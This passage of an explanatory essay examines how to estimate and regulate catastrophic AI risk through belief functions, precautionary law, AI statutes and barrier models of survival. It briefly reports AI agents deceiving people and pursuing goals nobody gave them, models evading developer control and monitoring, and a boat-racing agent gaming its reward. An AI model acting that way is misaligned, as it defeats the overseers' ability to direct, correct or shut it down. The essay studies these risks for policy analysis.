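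Dempster's rule produces a lower figure than either expert gave because it treats each expert as a separate piece of evidence. Both consider catastrophe unlikely, so together they make it look less likely still. Ordinary Bayesian updating from a prior of 50% gives the same 4.2%. If the experts instead have no evidence against catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, their triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. They no longer contradict each other, and under both rules Belief in catastrophe rises to 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%, with a Plausibility of 100%.

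The difference grows with more experts. Suppose ten of them say 20%. If each is 80% certain that there will be no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives a combined probability of catastrophe of about one in a million (0.2¹⁰ against 0.8¹⁰). If the remaining 80% is ignorance, the combined Belief in catastrophe is 89%.

Both calculations require the experts' evidence to be independent, but AI researchers mostly read the same papers. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average, so ten experts who all say 20% stay at 20%. He also considers an analyst who places only 30% trust in the original two experts, whose estimates were 15% and 20%, and counts the rest as ignorance. Their triplets become [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. Dempster's and Yager's rules now nearly agree, with Beliefs of 7.8% and 7.6%, because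 the experts hardly contradict each other. Logarithmic pooling gives 5.2%. With this much ignorance, whether the evidence is treated as independent affects the result more than the choice between Dempster's and Yager's rules.

The two rules differ most when experts strongly disagree. Sentz and Ferson describe an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure that it is concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Under Dempster's rule, the tumour is certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of 0.01% and assigns the other 99.99% to ignorance, which is closer to a sensible conclusion.

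### Proof and truth

Pearl's deeper objection is that Belief measures the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, whereas people making decisions usually need the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter will toss a fair coin and guess ham if it lands heads and turkey if it lands tails, and Paul will win $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50% whichever sandwich Mary made. But while he doesn't know which it is, his Belief that he will win is zero, because neither heads nor tails would guarantee it. If he learns which it is, his Belief jumps to 50%, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win.

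Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to find out what is in the sandwich, even though the answer makes no difference to their chances. A government that restricted AI only once Belief in catastrophe passed some threshold could make the same mistake by commissioning a study that would trigger the restriction whatever it found.

Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility reliably measures ignorance. Suppose one of three prisoners will be executed, each with probability 1/3. The first asks a guard to name one of the other two who will go free, and the guard names the second. The first prisoner's risk now depends on which name the guard would choose if both of the others were going free. If he would always name the second prisoner, the risk is 1/2, and if he would always name the third, it is zero. Nobody knows how the guard would choose, so the risk could be anywhere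 from zero to 1/2. Yet Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap between them is zero despite this ignorance.

Shafer replies that nobody should apply the rule here, because it requires evidence without systematic bias and the guard will never name the prisoner who asked. Bayesian updating fails for the same reason if it ignores how the guard chose whom to name. Shafer's reply resolves the puzzle but limits when the theory can be used. AI companies and campaigners also choose what to publish, so analysts would often struggle to show that their evidence meets his condition.

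Lohn quotes Pearl's remark that Belief and Plausibility "offer a rich language for describing the evidence gathered", but Pearl adds in the next sentence that the available methods of combining evidence cannot use this richness. Lohn admits that the rules for combining evidence can give strange and varied results, and that experts who state the strength of their evidence are still trying to "quantify the unknowable". Their answers may even be less accurate than probabilities, because forecasters have had more practice with probabilities. He hopes that it may be easier to judge an expert's reliability than the truth of what the expert says, as it can be with a witness. But no group of experts has a record of being right or wrong about superintelligence, whereas Shafer could judge Betty by the record of similar witnesses. Lohn mainly wants to help people communicate about risk, and his two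 extra questions can do that even for policymakers who never use the rules.

### Likelihood and confidence

Everyday English already distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Gülden Ülkümen, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle, 2016) showed that people tend to say "I'm 80% sure" when they are missing knowledge and "there's an 80% chance" when they think an outcome is random. The pattern appeared in two years of *New York Times* articles and in participants' judgments of which wording sounded more natural for various events.

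They also gave participants statements about the same events, worded with either "sure" or "chance". Participants took "sure" to mean that the speaker was relying on knowledge of the particular case, and "chance" to mean that the speaker was thinking about how often such things happen. When other participants completed sentences that began with one of the two wordings, their answers followed the same pattern. So someone who hears of a "more than 10% chance" of extinction, as the CBS News headline about Hubinger put it, may picture a frequency that nobody has measured.

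Pearl notes that a person who says "I think it's true, but I'm only 20% sure" still expects the listener to become more confident in the claim. Belief has this effect, which supports Lohn's suspicion that some experts state their Beliefs as probabilities. Suppose a listener puts the risk of extinction at 1% and hears an expert say 25%. If the expert means Belief and has no evidence against extinction, Pearl's conversion raises the listener's estimate only to about 1.3%. If the expert means a probability and the listener defers to it, the estimate rises to 25%.

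The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, avoids some of this confusion by using two scales. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, while a separate rating, from very low to very high confidence, reflects how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Risk scientists have a similar practice. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends stating whether the knowledge behind a probability is strong, moderate or weak. A careful study of a subject with little data should still report weak knowledge, because the rating does not measure the quality of the analysis.

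"Confidence" can itself be vague. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, found that American intelligence agencies' guidelines on confidence mixed together the number of sources, the quality of information, gaps in knowledge and more. They propose stating how much a judgment depends on evidence about the case instead of prior assumptions, how widely reasonable people's estimates could vary, and how much new information might change the estimate. In one experiment, each of the three separately influenced how national security professionals evaluated high-stakes decisions. In another, people without national security training could tell the three apart when making political forecasts.

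A probability can be high even when the evidence is thin. In 2007 Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building. Hayden had no doubt that it was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts couldn't find the programme's other parts, such as a plant for reprocessing fuel, so he could report this conclusion only with low confidence. Bush decided not to strike, because his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat and a low-confidence estimate could hardly justify an attack.

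That decision was partly about legitimacy, like Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about restrictions on AI. A government that wants to use force or ban a product may have to show its evidence as well as minimise expected losses. For that purpose, Belief may be a better guide than probability, just as a court requires proof of guilt rather than a good chance of it.

### A range in place of a number

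Another way to express ignorance is to give a range of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, an evaluator who can't defend a figure of 40% says instead that an AI model has a 25% to 50% chance of producing inaccurate information. This means the evaluator considers an error at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

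Giving a range is an honest way to express ignorance, but it may not be enough to decide what to do. The safeguard in the minister's decision costs £2 billion and halves the chance of a £100 billion disaster, so it is worth buying if the probability of disaster is above 4%. If the minister's advisers say "between 1% and 10%", the safeguard saves between £0.5 billion and £5 billion on average, and the minister can't tell from the range whether to buy it.

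The minister could plan for the worst case and buy it, but this amounts to acting as if the probability were 10%. It would also treat a range of 0% to 10% the same as a range of 9% to 10%, although the second is far more alarming. Using the middle of the range, 5.5%, also favours buying, but the minister then relies on a single number again.

President Barack Obama faced a range like this in 2011, when his advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, at anything from 30% to 95%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion" and settled on about 50%. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range always implies a single number for the purpose of choosing between actions. If estimates of 40% and 80% seem equally credible, the decision-maker should use 60%.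 They think the president's advisers should give one probability and say separately how much it might change if he waited for more intelligence.

Their argument works when people can say how credible each estimate is. Defenders of imprecise probabilities can answer that they don't know this, and that giving 40% and 80% equal weight adds an assumption the evidence doesn't support. Many people would also rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black marbles than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. Friedman and Zeckhauser call this irrational, because it implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. The preference is consistent if people are betting according to Belief, since their Beliefs in red and in black need not add up to 100%. But the minister still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard, and a defender of ranges has to supply a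 rule for deciding.

### Scenarios before numbers

All these methods require someone to have already named the catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts can't yet list many of the disasters that advanced AI might cause, so they have nothing to assign a probability or a range to. By contrast, a drug regulator may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and roughly how much harm it does. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

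Carpenter and colleagues therefore want disciplined storytelling to come before numerical estimates. One team would write a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and what might have prevented it. Insurance underwriters would then estimate how often such an event would occur and how much damage it would do. After publishing the story and the estimates, the teams would start on another story. The US government's Terrorism Risk Insurance Program already does something similar. It has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, specifying the amount of explosive, the time of day and the wind.

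The paper's mathematical model divides catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have only imagined and those that "God alone knows". If an imagined event happens λ times a year on average and does ξ of damage each time, it adds λ × ξ to the expected yearly loss. Suppose an analyst who doesn't write scenarios would have thought of the event anyway with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the loss by

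(1 − π) × λ × ξ.

For example, a disaster that happens once in a thousand years and costs £50 billion adds £50 million to the expected yearly loss. An analyst with a one in five chance of thinking of it would miss £40 million of that on average.

This benefit depends on the underwriters being roughly right. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated damage but assume that they average out to zero, and the estimates can't be checked against a real catastrophe. A vivid story can also seem more probable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less probable. The paper recommends keeping the writers separate from the underwriters, which may help. The model also assumes that catastrophes arrive at a constant average rate. This assumption suits insured losses, which recur, better than a permanent loss of control, which could happen only once and may depend on a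 single unknown fact about how AI systems turn out.

The process also cannot show how many disasters no one has imagined. Models that break a catastrophe into steps have the same problem. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have written many scenarios may become overconfident and underestimate the risks they have still not thought of.

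## The view that a credible catastrophe justifies precaution

Advocates of precaution think governments can act before anyone has estimated the probability of a disaster or listed every disaster that might happen. The best-known version of their principle comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not put off affordable protection merely because the science is still uncertain. Janssen and van Asselt, who study how European courts handle the principle, quote this rule and add that the principle has no single accepted definition.

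The Rio wording removes an excuse for delay but doesn't require anyone to act. A stronger version requires whoever creates a danger to show that it is acceptable. Under European pesticide law, for example, an applicant must show that a substance does not harm human or animal health before anyone can sell it.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues apply the precautionary principle to AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They cite experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that nobody had given them, and conclude that developers need a safer alternative to ever more autonomous agents. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. In October 2025 Bengio and Hinton also signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad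 scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also want to stop superintelligence, but they are confident enough of catastrophe that they don't need a principle for acting under ignorance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

### Choosing the least bad worst case

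The simplest rule for acting without probabilities is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government must permit or forbid an AI system that would bring £100 billion of benefits if it is safe and do £1,000 billion of damage if it isn't. Forbidding it brings neither gain nor loss. The worst outcome of permitting it is £1,000 billion of damage, so a government following maximin would forbid it.

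If p is the probability that the system is dangerous, the expected value of permitting it is

£100 billion × (1 − p) − £1,000 billion × p,

which is positive if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. Maximin gives the same answer whether p is 50% or one in a billion.

Maximin is absurd as a rule for everyday life. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out in 1975 that someone in New York who followed it would turn down a much better job in Chicago because the flight might kill them. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), therefore limits maximin to cases that meet three conditions, which he takes from John Rawls's theory of justice. People must lack reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes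 must be realistic. Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the three conditions, since the risk of flying is well known and the better job matters a great deal.

Extinction clearly meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development, but their argument that nobody can estimate the risk helps to show that the condition about probabilities is met too. A Bayesian would reply that people who lack a reliable estimate can still rule out some probabilities, so they are not completely ignorant.

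It is more doubtful that people care little about the gains. Someone who is healthy and comfortable might happily do without superintelligence, but someone with an incurable disease might not if a superintelligence could find the cure.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein puts more weight on such gains. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, because it is likely to make people worse off. He allows that it can make sense when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is catastrophic. But he hesitates to apply it if removing the danger would be very expensive or mean giving up very large benefits. He also warns that some technologies offer a chance of "miracles", outcomes as good as the worst cases are bad. Superintelligence might bring either, so it is one of the hardest cases for his version of the rule.

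### When waiting is dangerous too

Sunstein made a more basic objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), arguing that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option because every option carries risks, including taking precautions. Delaying AI might leave people without a defence against a pandemic, or give a less careful developer time to build superintelligence first. Suppose the system in the example would also have prevented another disaster costing £1,000 billion. Forbidding it could then turn out as badly as permitting it, so maximin would favour neither.

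Advocates of precaution can reply that the two mistakes differ in how easily people can correct them. A government that forbids a safe system this year can permit it next year, but nobody can undo an extinction. Suppose the £100 billion of benefits would arrive at £10 billion a year over the next ten years, and that a test taking one year would reveal whether the system is dangerous. Waiting for the test costs £10 billion if the system is safe and saves £1,000 billion if it isn't. On average, waiting is better if

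1,000 × p > 10 × (1 − p),

which means if p is above about 1%. A government that can't tell whether the probability is 2% or 20% can still decide to wait.

This argument is much more modest than maximin, but it still needs a rough probability, and it depends on the test being informative. If nobody learns anything during the year, the government faces the same gamble at the end of it and has lost £10 billion of benefits if the system is safe. If a rival builds a similar system in the meantime, the delay may not have prevented anything, and it could have made matters worse if the rival took less care.

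Some precautions don't involve waiting. Stix and colleagues recommend limiting the settings in which organisations use AI systems, the tools those systems can reach and the actions they can take, so that each system has only the permissions it needs for its task. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, organisations will have lost some convenience and can relax the limits. Stix and colleagues give no numerical estimate of the risk, and their advice doesn't depend on one, but they consider it highly unlikely that society would never face a threat of losing control.

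### Who has to prove what

Disputes about precaution are often disputes about the burden of proof. Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's comparison between hospitals and courts. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be something else, because missing a real one would be much worse. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free in order to protect the innocent. Price thinks society should treat warnings about AI more like emergency rooms treat chest pain.

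The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. If developers can't show that superintelligence would be safe and their critics can't show that it would be dangerous, whoever has the burden loses. In that case, assigning the burden largely decides whether development may go ahead, so it needs as much justification as a ban or a permit would.

How much the developer has to prove also matters, because nobody can prove that a product carries no risk. Price suggested a maximum risk of about one in ten million, taken from commercial aviation, but safe trials could not establish that. It would take about 30 million independent trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the risk per trial was so low, and trials of weaker systems would provide little evidence about a superintelligence. The developer would have to argue from the system's design instead, and regulators would have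 to judge whether the argument was sound, as they would with the safety reports for particle colliders.

At present, requiring proof of safety to the standard of aviation amounts to banning superintelligence. Many advocates of precaution would accept that. If they prefer a lower standard, somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the case for precaution no longer avoids the question of probability.

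### Antibiotics in animal feed

Precaution also needs a test of credibility, or anyone could block a technology by inventing a story in which it destroys the world. European judges had to set such a test in a 2002 case about antibiotics.

For years, farmers had added low doses of antibiotics to feed to make their animals grow faster. One of these antibiotics, virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made, belonged to a family of drugs that doctors could use against human infections. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts how a Danish veterinary laboratory warned that bacteria in animals could become resistant to the whole family and pass the resistance on to people. The laboratory admitted that there was no acute threat, since doctors in Denmark were not yet using the drugs.

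The European Community's scientific committee on animal nutrition concluded that Denmark's data did not justify a ban. Denmark then submitted a study on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread from animals to people, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed, citing the precautionary principle, and Pfizer sued.

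The Court of First Instance upheld the ban on 11 September 2002. It held that the authorities did not need to show conclusively that the risk was real or how serious it was, because the precautionary principle would have no purpose if they had to wait for the harm to occur. But they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture", and they could overrule their scientific advisers only if they gave reasons of at least the same scientific standard. In a press release reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals* (2002), the court explained that a risk entails "some probability" of harm and that authorities cannot aim for zero risk.

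The same judges gave more detail that day in a parallel case, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002). The scientific data available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk but need not fully demonstrate it. The public authorities then decide what probability and severity of harm society should tolerate. In doing so, they may consider whether the harm would be reversible. The judges regarded antibiotic resistance as virtually irreversible. If several measures would work, the authorities must choose the least onerous.

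The judgments therefore let governments act against a risk that is speculative in two of the senses distinguished earlier. Governments can act before the harm has ever happened and without an accepted model of its probability, because the data may be too poor for a full risk assessment. They can also act when it is uncertain whether the true risk is zero, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by "speculative". The judges excluded only risks whose mechanism is mere conjecture. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) reports that European courts still apply the rule, and that authorities can't require proof that no risk remains before lifting a restriction.

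This test differs greatly from maximin because it requires evidence of the danger and takes account of the drawbacks of precautions. It is less clear whether loss of control over AI would pass. In the antibiotics case, doctors had observed resistance around the world, and several studies supported a link with animal feed. With AI, researchers have observed deception and misspecified goals, but they have not seen these lead to a system that nobody can stop. A government would find it easier to defend measures against a damaging but recoverable loss of control than measures that make sense only if extinction is a real possibility. Even so, the judges in the antibiotics case gave the authorities wide discretion and looked only for manifest errors, so a court might well uphold a carefully reasoned measure.

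### The collider in court

In March 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider from operating. They feared that it might create a black hole, turn the Earth into a lump of exotic matter called a strangelet, or set off a runaway reaction involving magnetic monopoles, which are hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole.

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the feared injury was too speculative. The plaintiffs relied on a law that requires an environmental review of any "major Federal action". The judge noted that the United States had paid $531 million towards the collider, less than 10% of its cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She concluded that there had been no major federal action, and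 so she had no jurisdiction. She also rejected the plaintiffs' appeal to Europe's precautionary principle, which is not part of American law.

The appeal judges did call the fear speculative. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that Wagner lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because standing requires a "credible threat of harm" and he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". The court also found that the missing environmental review would not have caused the destruction of the Earth, and that a ruling against the American government could not have stopped CERN. The decision is not a precedent, and the judges didn't examine the physics.

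In the law of standing, "speculative" can describe ordinary worries. Three local governments recently challenged a presidential proclamation, partly because they feared losing tax revenue from companies that might mine uranium in future. The Ninth Circuit (2026) repeated that a future injury must be "imminent" and not "speculative", and ruled against them. Mining companies pay taxes, so the mechanism was not in doubt. The court had to decide whether the loss was close and certain enough for these governments to sue over it.

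A ruling of this kind doesn't stop a legislature from regulating the same risk. In the Pfizer case, judges reviewed a precaution that politicians had already chosen, whereas Wagner and Sancho wanted judges to impose one that politicians had not chosen. The trial judge wrote that Congress had not meant such scientific debates to proceed in federal court, and she quoted an earlier ruling that the political process was the proper forum for disagreements over policy.

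### Loss of control in AI law

California has since passed a law that covers loss of control. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of several things, such as "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

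The definition includes no probability and doesn't require a precedent or a model for calculating the odds. "Foreseeable" presumably excludes dangers that nobody can describe in advance, and "material" excludes trivial ones, but the law defines neither word. Like the judges in Luxembourg, California's legislators seem to have excluded only risks that are "speculative" in the sense of mere conjecture, but unlike the judges, they don't require scientific support for the mechanism. A gradual loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, fits the definition poorly because the harm has to arise from a single incident.

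Despite this broad definition, SB 53 places fairly light requirements on companies. Large developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must explain the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. All developers of these models must tell the state within 15 days of discovering that a loss of control has killed or injured someone. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it.

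The law is precautionary mainly in the sense that it gathers information, which is easy to justify even if the danger turns out to be small. It does not set a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back, and developers do not have to convince the state that a model is safe before releasing it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out, and the bill text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeats California's phrase about evading control. New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter, at 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

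An earlier version of the bill came closer to requiring a probability, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In everyday speech, an estimate like Hubinger's, a 10% chance of killing everyone, does not make extinction probable, but it would be hard to deny that the risk is material.

California and New York also forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes for New York. California exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly publishes its best guess at a probability should therefore face little legal risk if the guess proves wrong, but one that privately estimates a 10% chance of catastrophe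 and announces that its models pose no danger could face penalties.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further. The independent experts who drafted its safety chapter describe the code, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, as a voluntary way for companies to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is one of four risks that companies must always assess, along with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and weapons such as biological or nuclear ones. Companies must judge both how likely and how severe the harm would be, as the Georgetown research centre CSET explains, but they can do so in words instead of giving a percentage. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks that nobody can yet assess fully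 because data are lacking.

Companies that sign the code must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, then add safeguards until they are below it, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*. Of the three sets of rules, this comes closest to making developers show that their models are safe, but it lets the developer choose the acceptable level of risk. In the antibiotics cases, the judges left that choice to public authorities because scientists have no political responsibility for what society should tolerate, which is also true of companies.

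A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would involve the government more directly, by having the Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios. The estimate would depend heavily on how loss of control is defined. The bill's definition, as Stix and colleagues quote it, covers any scenario in which an AI system pursues goals other than those its designers intended. Read literally, that includes the boat-racing agent that went round in circles collecting points, so the probability is 100% because a loss of control has already happened.

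## Whether uncertainty about each step raises or lowers the estimate

The Hawley and Blumenthal bill would require the US Department of Energy to estimate the likelihood of losing control of AI. The department's staff would probably break the question into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. Each step is easier to think about than the whole, but nobody knows its exact probability. That uncertainty can raise the final estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the same unknown facts affect several steps.

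### Four barriers

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), begin with the ways in which humanity could survive. Extremely powerful AI may be too hard for anyone to build. Humanity may ban it. Powerful systems may have benign goals, or at least no reason to destroy us. Or people may reliably detect and disable the systems that do have a reason. AI destroys humanity only if all four barriers fail, so the probability of destruction is

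P(technical limit fails) × P(ban fails) × P(benign goals fail) × P(oversight fails),

where each probability after the first assumes that the earlier barriers have already failed.

The paper gives no single estimate of its own. It works through several imaginary forecasters, who differ over the chance that each barrier holds if the earlier ones have failed:

| Forecaster | Technical limit | Ban | Benign goals | Oversight | Probability of destruction |
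|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist unreasonable, because every barrier faces serious difficulties. A ban, for example, would have to hold worldwide even though each country could gain by breaking it. They conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Someone who is 80% confident that a technical limit or a ban will prevent powerful AI must still be 75% confident that at least one of the other two barriers will hold to get the risk down to 5% (20% × 25%).

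This figure isn't comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because it covers a few thousand years instead of a decade. It also includes near-extinction and a permanent loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Oversight is much more likely to fail over such a long period, since small independent risks add up, as they did with SketchyBot.

Critics also dispute the individual probabilities. Svarc argues in *Defending Alignment* that the paper gives no good reason to rate benign goals as unlikely. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet we don't conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues replied in December 2025 that countries deter one another because their strength is comparable, whereas people might have no way to deter a superintelligence. A moderate optimist who agreed with Svarc and raised the chance of benign goals from 50% to 90%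 would lower their estimate of the total risk from 6.25% to 1.25%.

### Strong and weak barriers

Suppose the analysts give each barrier a 50% chance of failing, but only because they can't tell whether it is strong, with a 20% chance of failing, or weak, with an 80% chance. They consider the two equally likely. If the four unknowns are independent, there are 16 equally likely combinations:

| Weak barriers | Combinations | Risk of destruction in each |
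|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2⁴ = 0.16% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.8 × 0.2³ = 0.64% |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8² × 0.2² = 2.56% |
| 3 | 4 | 0.8³ × 0.2 = 10.24% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.8⁴ = 40.96% |

The mean risk is

(1 × 0.16% + 4 × 0.64% + 6 × 2.56% + 4 × 10.24% + 1 × 40.96%) / 16 = 6.25%.

The analysts would get the same figure if they knew that every barrier had a 50% chance of failing. Independent uncertainty about the steps therefore doesn't change the mean. But it lowers the median to 2.6%, because when the combinations are ranked by risk, the middle ones have two weak barriers.

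As with SketchyBot's monthly rate, the mean is the right figure for expected losses, while the median describes only a middle combination. The risk is 2.6% or less in 11 of the 16 combinations, but the other five account for 82% of the total risk. The analysts can therefore truthfully say both that the barriers probably keep the risk below 3% and that the probability of destruction is above 6%.

Confusing the mean and the median can be expensive. Suppose 16 countries, one for each combination, all face the earlier choice of whether to buy a £2 billion safeguard that halves the chance of a £100 billion disaster. Without safeguards, they should expect one disaster between them (16 × 6.25%). Buying 16 safeguards costs £32 billion and saves £50 billion on average. The safeguard pays for itself when the chance of disaster is 4%. The median is lower than that, so ministers who relied on the median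 would wrongly refuse to buy.

The mean does change if one unknown fact determines the strength of all four barriers. Perhaps AI will improve either slowly enough for people to adapt or too fast for any barrier to work well. All four are then strong or all four are weak, and the mean is

(0.16% + 40.96%) / 2 = 20.6%.

No median is much use here, since half the probability lies at 0.16% and the other half at 41%.

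Analysts who follow the formula of Cappelen and colleagues correctly also arrive at 20.6%. The first barrier fails with probability 50%. Its failure is evidence that the barriers are weak, and raises the probability of this to 80%. The second therefore fails with probability 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. By the same reasoning the third fails with probability 76% and the fourth with 79%, and the product of the four is 20.6%. An analyst who enters 50% every time is assuming that the failure of one barrier is no evidence about the next. (The same kind of dependence made a second copy of SketchyBot a poor guard against the first.)

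Weakness in one barrier can also make another stronger. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that accidents could persuade governments to ban powerful AI. If so, a world with poor oversight may have more accidents and therefore a better chance of a ban. If exactly one of these two barriers is weak and the other two barriers remain independent, the mean risk falls to 4% (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5).

Benign goals and oversight seem more likely to share weaknesses. Cappelen and colleagues describe the difficulties facing the barriers as structurally independent, but they acknowledge that an AI system in conflict with people would also be harder to control. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven alignment techniques against seven ways they can fail, and stresses that several layers of protection add nothing if they all fail under the same conditions.

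### The case for 1.6%

Alex Bates relied on the gap between typical risk and mean risk in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Bates adapted the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-step model of catastrophe and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Bates told them to assume that someone invents artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human abilities. Multiplying their average answers gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI.

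Bates then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts. For each one, a computer picked one answer to each of the six steps, possibly from different people, and multiplied the six answers. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and chose 1.6% as the headline figure.

That figure is a geometric mean, which comes from multiplying *n* numbers and taking the *n*th root. It gives very low numbers much more influence than an ordinary mean does. In the four-barrier example the geometric mean is 2.6%, the same as the median. It is still 2.6% when a single unknown determines all four barriers and the probability of destruction is 20.6%. (Bates averaged odds instead of probabilities, which would change these two results to 2.7% and 3.2%.)

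Bates argues that high answers cannot cancel out low ones. If four steps each have a probability of 60% and the fifth has 10%, the product is about 1%, and even a sixth step with a probability of 100% can't raise it. This is true within a single forecast, but other forecasts combine several high answers by chance, and they raise the mean. Because the computer picked each answer independently, the mean of the 5,000 results should be close to the original 18.7%, though Bates puts it at perhaps 15%.

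The method came from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why we see no aliens. Bates explains it with an example from Scott Alexander, in which God tosses a coin and creates ten billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but we shouldn't be surprised to see none, so the average is a poor guide to the chance that there are none. With AI, however, the uncertain quantity is itself the probability of catastrophe. If a coin toss determined whether that probability was 100% or zero, the chance of catastrophe would be 50%, which is the arithmetic mean, while the geometric mean would be zero.

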